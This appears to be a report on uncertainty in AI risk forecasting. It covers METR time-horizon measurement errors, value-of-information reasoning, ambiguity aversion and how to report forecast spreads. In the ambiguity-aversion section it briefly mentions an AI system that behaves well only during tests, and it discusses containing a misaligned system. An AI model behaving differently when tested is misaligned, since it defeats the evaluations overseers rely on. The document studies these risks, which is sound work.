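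The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks that the AI can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If a resample leaves out most of the failures, the estimated horizon becomes much longer. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

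METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 but acknowledged that the suite still had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models' abilities (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks make it easier to tell strong AI systems apart, but the task lengths are less certain because the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates.

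### Errors the intervals leave out

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on its own choices of method.

| Source of error | Size | Do the published intervals include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | For recent models, 50% horizon up to 35% lower and 80% horizon up to 100% higher | No |
| Using only private tasks | 50% horizon usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Partly, since some resamples omit public tasks |
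| Noise in human task times | 50% horizon of the best models perhaps 30% lower (anywhere from 0% to 60%) | No |
| Regularisation mistake, since corrected | Correcting it lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 20% | No |

The shape of the logistic curve can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few of them flatten the whole curve, which then drops below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and reversed both effects.

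METR tried several other curves and tested each on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI predicted these best. With that curve, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI might have seen them in training. Excluding them cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from four machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

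The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Even errors that are equally likely in both directions can bias the result, because the tasks that seem longest are disproportionately those with overestimated lengths. An AI that solves them then appears to have done harder work than it did.

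METR can't remove the noise from its data, so it added more, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to guess the horizon with no noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats the figure as very rough because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

METR's calculation mistakenly included a regularisation term that penalised steep curves. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones until METR corrected the mistake on 3 March.

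METR found that reasonable alternative analyses generally gave results within its published intervals, but this is less reassuring when several changes apply at once. Correcting for noise and dropping the public tasks gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the interval. With both changes, two of the other curves METR tried give horizons slightly below the interval.

Other corrections raise the horizon. METR averages only successful human attempts, leaving out people who gave up on a task or got it wrong. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. In the same analysis, including the uncertainty in human times made the intervals 14% wider.

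### From hours to months

With steady doubling, an error in today's horizon moves the forecast date by

doubling time × log₂(measured horizon/true horizon).

If the true horizon is half the measured one, the milestone arrives one doubling time later than forecast, no matter how far away it is. The table uses a doubling time of four months.

| Change to the measured horizon | Shift in the forecast date |
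|---|---|
| 20% lower (largest effect of the regularisation mistake) | 1.3 months later |
| 35% lower (largest effect of another curve) | 2.5 months later |
| 11h 59m to 7h 11m (no public tasks) | 3 months later |
| 11h 59m to 5h 20m (no public tasks, noise removed) | 4.7 months later |
| 12 hours to 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 4.7 months later |
| 12 hours to 66 hours (top of the interval) | 9.8 months earlier |

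These shifts are small compared with some disagreements about timelines. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo differed on the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and their gap amounts to almost 22 months at the same doubling time. Better measurement of current systems can't settle that disagreement.

Some errors cancel out. METR says its contractors probably take longer than a professional would in an ordinary job, because they know less about the project. Suppose they take twice as long, so that a measured 12 hours is six hours of an insider's work. If the forecast's target is a year of an insider's work, the forecast date moves four months later. If the target is a year of a contractor's work, the date doesn't change, because the factor of 2 applies to both the measured time and the target.

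### Errors that bend the trend

Forecasters also estimate the doubling time from past horizons, so errors in those horizons can change the slope of the trend. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. If the factor grows as AI improves, the line gets steeper.

Suppose the true horizon doubles every six months, and the latest measurement is twice the true value. If every earlier measurement was also twice the true value, the forecaster still calculates a doubling time of six months. But if the measurement two years ago was correct and the error has grown since, the measured horizon grew 32-fold in those two years (five doublings), while the true horizon grew 16-fold (four doublings). The forecaster then calculates a doubling time of 4.8 months.

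| True distance to the milestone | Correct forecast | Same error throughout | Error that has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings | 30 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| 10 doublings | 60 months | 54 months | 43 months |
| 15 doublings | 90 months | 84 months | 67 months |

The shared error makes the forecast six months too early for every milestone. The growing error makes it 11 months too early for the nearest milestone and 23 months too early for the furthest.

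Several of METR's errors grow as models improve. The regularisation mistake biased the estimates for weak and strong models in opposite directions. Noise in the human completion times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of curve matters most for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite.

The trend still seems fairly robust to noise in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If a milestone is ten doublings away and the doubling time is four months, a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date by four months, about as much as a factor of 2 error in today's horizon.

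METR's stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If they did, they would have finished those tasks faster than a typical contractor, and METR would have underestimated the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones. Horizons would then be growing faster than the chart shows.

The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the doubling time while horizons were between 2 and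 30 minutes would overestimate how fast they grow later.

The published intervals don't show which errors are shared, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each AI. If the suite contains tasks that suit AI systems unusually well, all of their horizons will be too long. A simulation that draws each horizon independently from its own interval would turn this shared error into random scatter around the trend, overstating the uncertainty in the slope and understating the uncertainty in the level.

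### Measured tasks and real work

A bootstrap can only draw tasks that METR put in the suite. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs also involve other people, knowledge of earlier work and results that are hard to score. If AI systems do worse at such work, testing them on a thousand more tasks like METR's would narrow the interval without making it more accurate for forecasting when AI can do a job.

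METR's researchers found that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The best systems had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

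AI companies have also begun to publish data on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably around three hours. If the agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of a working week on METR's suite, the two horizons differ by a factor of roughly 13, or 15 months at four months per doubling.

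The gap looks larger at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Taken at face value, a 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by 20 months, far more than METR's intervals suggest for Opus 4.6.

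However, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no AI could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose an AI follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, but 17.5% of its assigned tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password. To succeed on 80% of all its tasks, it has to succeed on 97% of the possible ones. The impossible tasks alone cut its 80% horizon 33-fold, but cut its 50% horizon only by about half. Five more doublings would not make those tasks possible, so the 20 months may greatly overstate the delay.

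The effect on the trend is harder to judge. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different horizons. If real work follows the same pattern, the gap between METR's suite and real work stays constant and delays the milestone by a fixed number of months. But Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, a doubling time taken from METR's suite is too short for real work, and the forecast error grows with the distance to the milestone. Four months of data from one company is too little to show whether the slower growth will continue.

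## When the spread should change a decision

Narrowing the range of a forecast takes time and money, whether forecasters test AI systems on longer tasks or survey more experts. The effort is worthwhile only if the result could change what somebody does.

Only the mean probability matters for a simple bet if the bettor can't investigate first and the bet doesn't affect the event. The spread can also matter for decisions about AI risk, because people can often investigate before they choose, and their precautions may work better in some scenarios than in others.

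### Finding out before acting

Suppose a catastrophe with probability *p* would cost 100, and a precaution that costs 4 would halve that probability. The precaution prevents an average loss of 50*p*, for a net gain of 50*p* − 4, so it is worth taking if *p* is above 8%. At 10%, the net gain is 1.

Now suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The precaution loses 3.5 if the risk is 1% and gains 5.5 if it is 19%, so it still gains 1 on average, and someone who has to decide immediately should still take it. But someone who can first learn the true risk will skip the precaution if it is 1%, and so gains either 0 or 5.5, an average of 2.75. The information is therefore worth 1.75. If the two possible risks are 9.9% and 10.1%, the precaution is worth taking either way, so the information is worth nothing.

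This difference is the value of information:

E[max(0, 50*p* − 4)] − max(0, E[50*p* − 4]).

The first term is the average gain of someone who learns *p* before choosing, and the second is the gain of someone who chooses without learning it. The result can't be negative, because anyone who learns *p* can ignore it and choose as before.

The value also depends on how much the precaution costs. In the table, the risk is always equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

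| Cost of halving the risk | Average gain without information | Average gain with information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The information matters only when the precaution's cost is moderate, because a very cheap precaution is worth taking in both worlds and a very expensive one in neither. The information is worth most when the precaution costs 5, because the decision is then evenly balanced.

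Research rarely gives a certain answer. If a study identifies the right world 80% of the time, a "safe" result lowers the expected risk to 4.6%, which is low enough to skip the precaution and save its cost of 4. This study is worth 0.85. If a study is right only 60% of the time, a "safe" result leaves the risk at 8.2%, and the precaution is still worth taking. The study is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the decision. Two independent studies with 60% accuracy are worth 0.19 together, because two "safe" results lower the risk to 6.5%, which is low enough to skip the precaution.

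### Value of information in practice

The concept of the value of information comes from business decision theory. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer defined it in 1959 as the expected monetary benefit of learning something before choosing. For people who also care about risk, later writers measured it as a gain in expected utility or as the most someone should pay for the information.

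Health economists use value of information analysis to choose which studies to fund. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, distinguish three quantities. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning every input to a model exactly. The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning one input or group of inputs exactly. The expected value of sample information is the gain from a particular study of a particular size, and the study is worth funding if that gain exceeds its cost.

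For example, one model estimates how many strokes a city or region would avoid each year by halving air pollution from transport, with a 95% range of 118 to 806. If the policy is worthwhile whenever it prevents at least 50 strokes a year, almost nothing a researcher could learn would change the decision, even though the range is wide. If it has to prevent 400, better estimates could be very valuable.

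When a model produces only an estimate and nobody has stated a decision, Jackson and colleagues measure the value of information as the expected reduction in the estimate's variance. For a single input, this is equivalent to the variance-based sensitivity analysis used for timeline models. This analysis can therefore show which input we should expect to narrow the forecast most if we learned its value, but not whether a narrower forecast would help anyone.

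The same limit applies to *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, given each possible answer. The institute reports that the average new question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is a good sign that careful interviews produce better questions, though the comparison rests on eight people's judgement. The comparison measures how far the answers would move a forecast, so a funder would still need to work out which decisions depend on that forecast.

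### Bates's house with faulty wiring

Bates thinks funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. In reply to a reader, Bates compares AI risk to buying a house. The estate agent says the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, so the buyer takes out expensive insurance. Then a builder explains that an electrician wired some of the houses in the area badly. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest have about 1%.

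The buyer now has better options than insuring against a 10% risk. If Smith did the wiring, the buyer should replace it or sell the house, and if not, the expensive insurance is a waste of money. Who did the wiring didn't matter before the buyer talked to the builder, but finding out is now the most useful thing to do.

An overall risk of 10% implies about an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring. If there is a fire in the first year, that chance rises to 92%, and the risk of fire the following year rises to 46%. If there is no fire, the risk for the following year falls to 6%. A homeowner can learn from a fire because the house may survive it or the owner can move, but people can't learn this way from a catastrophe that permanently disempowers them.

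Bates suggests preparing a separate strategy for each kind of world. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to keep control of it. In a low-risk world, they could treat AGI like natural pandemics, taking light precautions and responding on a massive scale if something goes wrong. Bates says knowing which strategy to use could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary defences. However, the low-risk strategy assumes that the first serious failure leaves time to respond.

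Elsewhere in the essay, Bates argues that the exact risk matters little for now, because many unfunded precautions are worth their cost whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%. If so, learning the risk has no value in deciding on those precautions, just as it had none for the precaution that cost 0.4. The case for spending heavily on information therefore depends on expensive measures, such as delaying AGI, that would be worthwhile in only some worlds.

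Bates would start with the containment of a misaligned system, the step that best separated the simulated worlds. Bates set aside the other informative step, whether anyone deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task, because an AI still kills most people in the worlds where someone does, and those worlds count as low-risk only because the AI is following orders. The essay's ranking is inconsistent, since its conclusion calls the difficulty of alignment the best early sign.

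Even a clear ranking wouldn't be enough to decide which research to fund, because a step that separates the worlds well in a simulation can still be very hard to study. If containment research could identify the right world only 60% of the time, it might be worth nothing, like the weaker study above.

### Many ways to divide the same risk

The reader who described the dangerous-ball lottery objected that replacing a single probability with a distribution adds nothing unless the forecaster is careful about what the distribution describes. In a two-stage version of the lottery, someone picks one of two urns at random and then draws a ball from it.

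The table shows why the choice of urns matters, even though the overall risk starts at 10% in every row. The third column uses the earlier precaution, which costs 4 and halves the risk in whichever urn comes up. The last column shows the overall risk if a different measure halves the chance of picking the worse urn.

| Chance of picking the worse urn | Risk in each urn | Value of learning which urn | Overall risk after halving the chance of the worse urn |
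|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.9% or 10.1% | 0 | 9.95% |
| 50% | 1% or 19% | 1.75 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% or 99.1% | 3.56 | 5.05% |

Information about which world we are in looks more valuable when the worlds are assigned risks that are further apart. If every world has a risk of either 0% or 100%, learning which one we are in would tell us whether the outcome will happen, which no research programme can do.

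The reader recommended dividing worlds by things the proposed measure can't change, estimating its effect in each world, and then averaging. If a measure can affect only the draw from the urn, it may have little left to change when the risk in the chosen urn is already 0.1% or 99.1%. But if it can affect which urn is chosen, it does the most good in the last row. The same distribution can therefore make a measure look nearly useless or very effective, depending on which stage the measure affects.

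Surveys don't show which stage that is. In the reader's example, a quarter of experts say there is almost no chance that aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI, and three quarters say it is almost certain. They may disagree about a fixed technical fact, which no policy can change, or about who will be able to build AGI. If only large, well-funded organisations can build it, they might easily add a team to align it, whereas many smaller groups might not. If the experts disagree about who can build AGI, restricting access could move the world from the dangerous scenario to the safe one.

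Another reader made a similar point with two hypothetical respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50%. One believes a literal coin toss in 2040 will decide the outcome. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research on how hard alignment is would be useless to the first respondent and very informative to the second, but Bates's survey would record the same answer from both.

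In a Forecasting Research Institute exercise that brought together people with opposing views, the concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If exactly one group is right, and each is equally likely to be, the mean risk is 10.1%. Finding out which group is right before deciding on the precaution that costs 4 is then worth about 1.97. This value is too high if both groups are partly right.

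### Worlds where effort makes little difference

The spread can also change a decision when no further information is available. One reader argued that if alignment risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, extra effort probably won't achieve much in either case. Although the mean risk is 50%, the first case is already fairly safe and the second is almost hopeless.

This would be true if the chance of success followed an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increased. A little extra effort would then reduce the risk in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when *p* is near 0% or 100%. The table shows the effect of a precaution that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 9/19, enough to halve a 10% risk.

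| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 50% | 32.1% | 17.9 |
| 99% | 97.9% | 1.1 |

If the risk is known to be 50%, the precaution prevents an average loss of 17.9 and is well worth its cost of 4. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the mean risk is still 50%, but the precaution prevents an average loss of only 0.8 and is not worth taking.

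How hard it is to improve the most dangerous worlds depends on the structure of the risk. In the made-up model where catastrophe requires six steps, the risk is 53.1% when every step has a probability of 0.9. Reducing one step to 0.3 cuts the risk to 17.7%, so a single good intervention can help a lot. In the model where survival requires six safeguards, the worst world has all six at 0.3, and raising one to 0.9 only increases the chance of survival from 0.07% to 0.22%. People who expect many independent things to go wrong therefore have more reason to doubt that modest measures will work, though they may also have more reason to avoid building the technology at all.

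### Disliking unknown odds

So far, the spread has affected decisions only through what people can learn or how well a precaution works. In some theories of choice, the spread itself also affects the decision. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) trace this idea, called ambiguity aversion, to a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg. One of Ellsberg's examples uses an urn of colored balls. In the version in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), the urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio.

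| Winning colours | Possible chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 33% |
| Red | 0% to 67% |
| Black or yellow | 33% to 100% |
| Red or yellow | 67% |

Many people prefer betting on black to betting on red, and also prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both preferences, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite. In each case, they choose the bet whose odds they know.

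Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule explains these choices by judging each option at the worst probability that the person considers possible. It needs only a range of probabilities, such as the bounds known in some methods as belief and plausibility. Applied to AI, the rule can justify a precaution that the mean doesn't support. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 11%, the precaution that costs 4 loses 1 on average, but it gains 1.5 at 11%, so it is worth taking under the rule.

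Following the rule can also mean rejecting a precaution. Suppose the risk is known to be 10%, and a precaution that costs 4 is equally likely to remove one or nine percentage points of it. The precaution gains 1 on average but loses 3 in the worst case, so someone following the rule would reject it. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours the option with the better worst case, which may not be the one people usually call cautious. Experiments have found ambiguity aversion mainly in choices about gains. In some studies of losses, which are closer to the case of a catastrophe, people preferred the unknown odds.

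The main objection is that someone who follows such a rule may refuse free information. Suppose a person plans to bet on "red or yellow", and can learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. If it isn't yellow, the chance of black is between 33% and 100%, and the chance of red is between 0% and 67%. Under the worst-case rule, the person now chooses black and abandons the original plan. Someone who foresees this will prefer not to find out whether the ball is yellow.

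Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the alternatives are no better. Someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind might pay a small fee for a "red or yellow" bet and end up with "black or yellow", which was available without the fee. Someone who always sticks to the original plan avoids this, but will let money already spent affect later choices. For example, suppose a winning bet pays 10, and a person who will later choose black or red can first pay to have yellow win too. Under the rule, they pay if the price is 3 and then choose red if the ball isn't yellow, but at a price of 4 they don't pay and then choose black. Once they know the ball isn't yellow, they face the same bets in both cases, and only the amount they have already spent differs.

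Defenders of ambiguity aversion have proposed ways to update the range of probabilities so that the original plan still looks best. But these methods make what a person concludes from the evidence depend on what they had planned to do, so they are hard to recommend to anyone trying to learn about AI risk. A forecaster who wants the spread to encourage research can make a better case from the value of information, which is never negative for someone who maximises the average outcome.

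Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people dislike unknown odds because, in ordinary life, an opponent may have rigged them. Some AI risks do involve an opponent, such as a hacker who looks for the weakest defence or an AI system that behaves well only during tests. Planning for the worst case makes sense for these risks because the opponent can respond to the plan. It makes less sense for uncertainty about how hard alignment is, because the difficulty doesn't depend on which precautions people choose.

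## How forecasters should report the spread

Bates's simulation produced 5,000 estimates of AI risk, and at least three headlines describe them accurately.

| Headline | What it describes | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "1.6%" | The geometric mean of odds | A catastrophe has a 1.6% chance of happening |
| "About 10%" | The arithmetic mean, 9.65% | Most of the results are near 10% |
| "Probably below 3%" | About half of the results are below 3% | A catastrophe has less than a 3% chance of happening |

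*'Dissolving' AI Risk* opens with the first headline, then warns that "means are misleading" and recommends the third. But "probably below 3%" combines two probabilities. "Probably" is about which world we live in, and the 3% is about the risk in that world. The headline also barely limits the overall risk, which is the mean of the results. If 51% of the results are below 3%, the mean could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%, depending on how far the results are from 3%.

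Readers also need to know what a figure assumes. Bates's figures assume that AGI exists and set no deadline, whereas Carlsmith's 5.1% includes a 35% chance that dangerous systems aren't feasible by 2070. Assuming they are feasible by then raises Carlsmith's figure to 7.9%, much closer to Bates's mean.

### One number, a range or a distribution

A single probability is compact, and people can bet on it or score it later. Molly Hickman, then working for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues for stating one in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, because people disagree about what phrases like "very unlikely" mean. But a single number doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it, and readers may not know whether it is large. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal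 Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. That is about a thousand times the highest probability they would accept under that label.

Readers can interpret a range only if they know which percentiles it covers and whose uncertainty it measures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. That range shows how much the experts disagreed, but not how unsure each of them was. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the institute's regular survey of 339 experts, disagreement and individual uncertainty each account for about half of the variation in forecasts. If "variation" here means variance, a range built only from the experts' central estimates understates the standard deviation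 by about 29%.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of figures. The experiments concerned facts such as migration numbers, so they are weaker evidence of how readers would react to a forecast whose upper limit is 48 times its lower limit.

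Bates prefers to show the whole distribution, which reveals the skew and lets readers calculate the mean or the share of results above any threshold. But the distribution doesn't show where the spread came from, since the same histogram could represent one person's doubts about a technical fact or 42 people's conflicting guesses.

### Dates that may never arrive

A median date can mislead if the milestone might not happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, will exist before 2100. The experts' median arrival year was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the 50% chance of arrival by that year by 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050.

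| Date | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would present a 40% chance as an even one. The overall median is in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different experts. The 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 covers both later arrival and no arrival at all, which forecasters should report separately if they can.

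Strictly speaking, the survey asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Similar wording caused a mistake in 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of that progress.

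titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the probability of rapid progress differs from the probability that a panel will choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The expert should give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid". The share of votes the expert expects "rapid" to receive is a third quantity, and at least one respondent admitted to answering the wrong question. The institute corrected its wording. It had asked about the panel so that it could score the answers later, which is a good reason to ask, but the answers still aren't probabilities of rapid progress. titotal suggested asking both questions.

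### Results under different assumptions

Forecasters can also give a separate result for each model or scenario. In the AI Futures Project's forecast for the Automated Coder, each forecaster weights three ways of projecting the date, and Lifland and colleagues let readers view each method's result separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) separates experts' answers by scenario for catastrophes in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers in two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

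| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This format shows how much the forecast depends on the assumption, but a reader who wants a single probability also needs to know how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two scenarios and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the risk by 2100 would be 4%. Reporting only the right-hand column would make the experts sound much more worried.

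The definition of the event matters even more than the scenario. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas. Readers need to know what each survey counted as catastrophic to tell whether this contradicts the institute's 1%.

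They would also need to know how the 18 risks are linked. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 85%. If they all happen together or not at all, that chance is 10%.

### Words for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses two scales to report uncertainty. The first assigns probability ranges to words, so "very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. The second rates the authors' confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Using both scales, a report can show whether a 5% risk was calculated from long records or guessed.

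Words alone don't convey probabilities well. Hickman cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave widely differing probabilities for the same phrases. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's probability terms on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

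The likelihood scale is also too coarse for small risks of enormous harm. A 0.12% risk of an AI catastrophe and a one-in-a-million risk are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 1,200 times as large. The confidence scale would be more useful for AI. A forecaster could give a number and add that they have low confidence in it.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to quantify that low confidence. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that ignorance matters more than chance in AI risk. He illustrates this with a six-sided die that has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides nobody has seen.

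Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star with strength 1/6, which Lohn calls "belief". Two sides definitely have no star, so at most four have one, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

For AI risk, he would replace the single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty in catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there will be no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from it:

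belief = *C*

plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn shows this with the 25% extinction risk that the concerned group in one Forecasting Research Institute study initially gave.

| Triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

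Someone with the first triplet has all the relevant evidence, most of which points to safety, while someone with the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn argues that policymakers should be told which one an expert means, and recommends also asking the expert how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

A triplet doesn't set betting odds. The precaution that costs 4 and halves the risk of losing 100 is worth taking if the risk is above 8%. The second triplet's belief is far below 8% and its plausibility is far above it. The probability formula gives 25%, but it ignores 99.6% of the triplet, and moving just 0.001 from *N* to *C* would double the answer to 50%. Another common rule, splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, gives 49.9%. A decision-maker has to choose one of these rules, because the triplet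 doesn't determine which to use.

Combining experts' estimates raises a similar problem. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

| What the remainder means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
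| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Same | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| Same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

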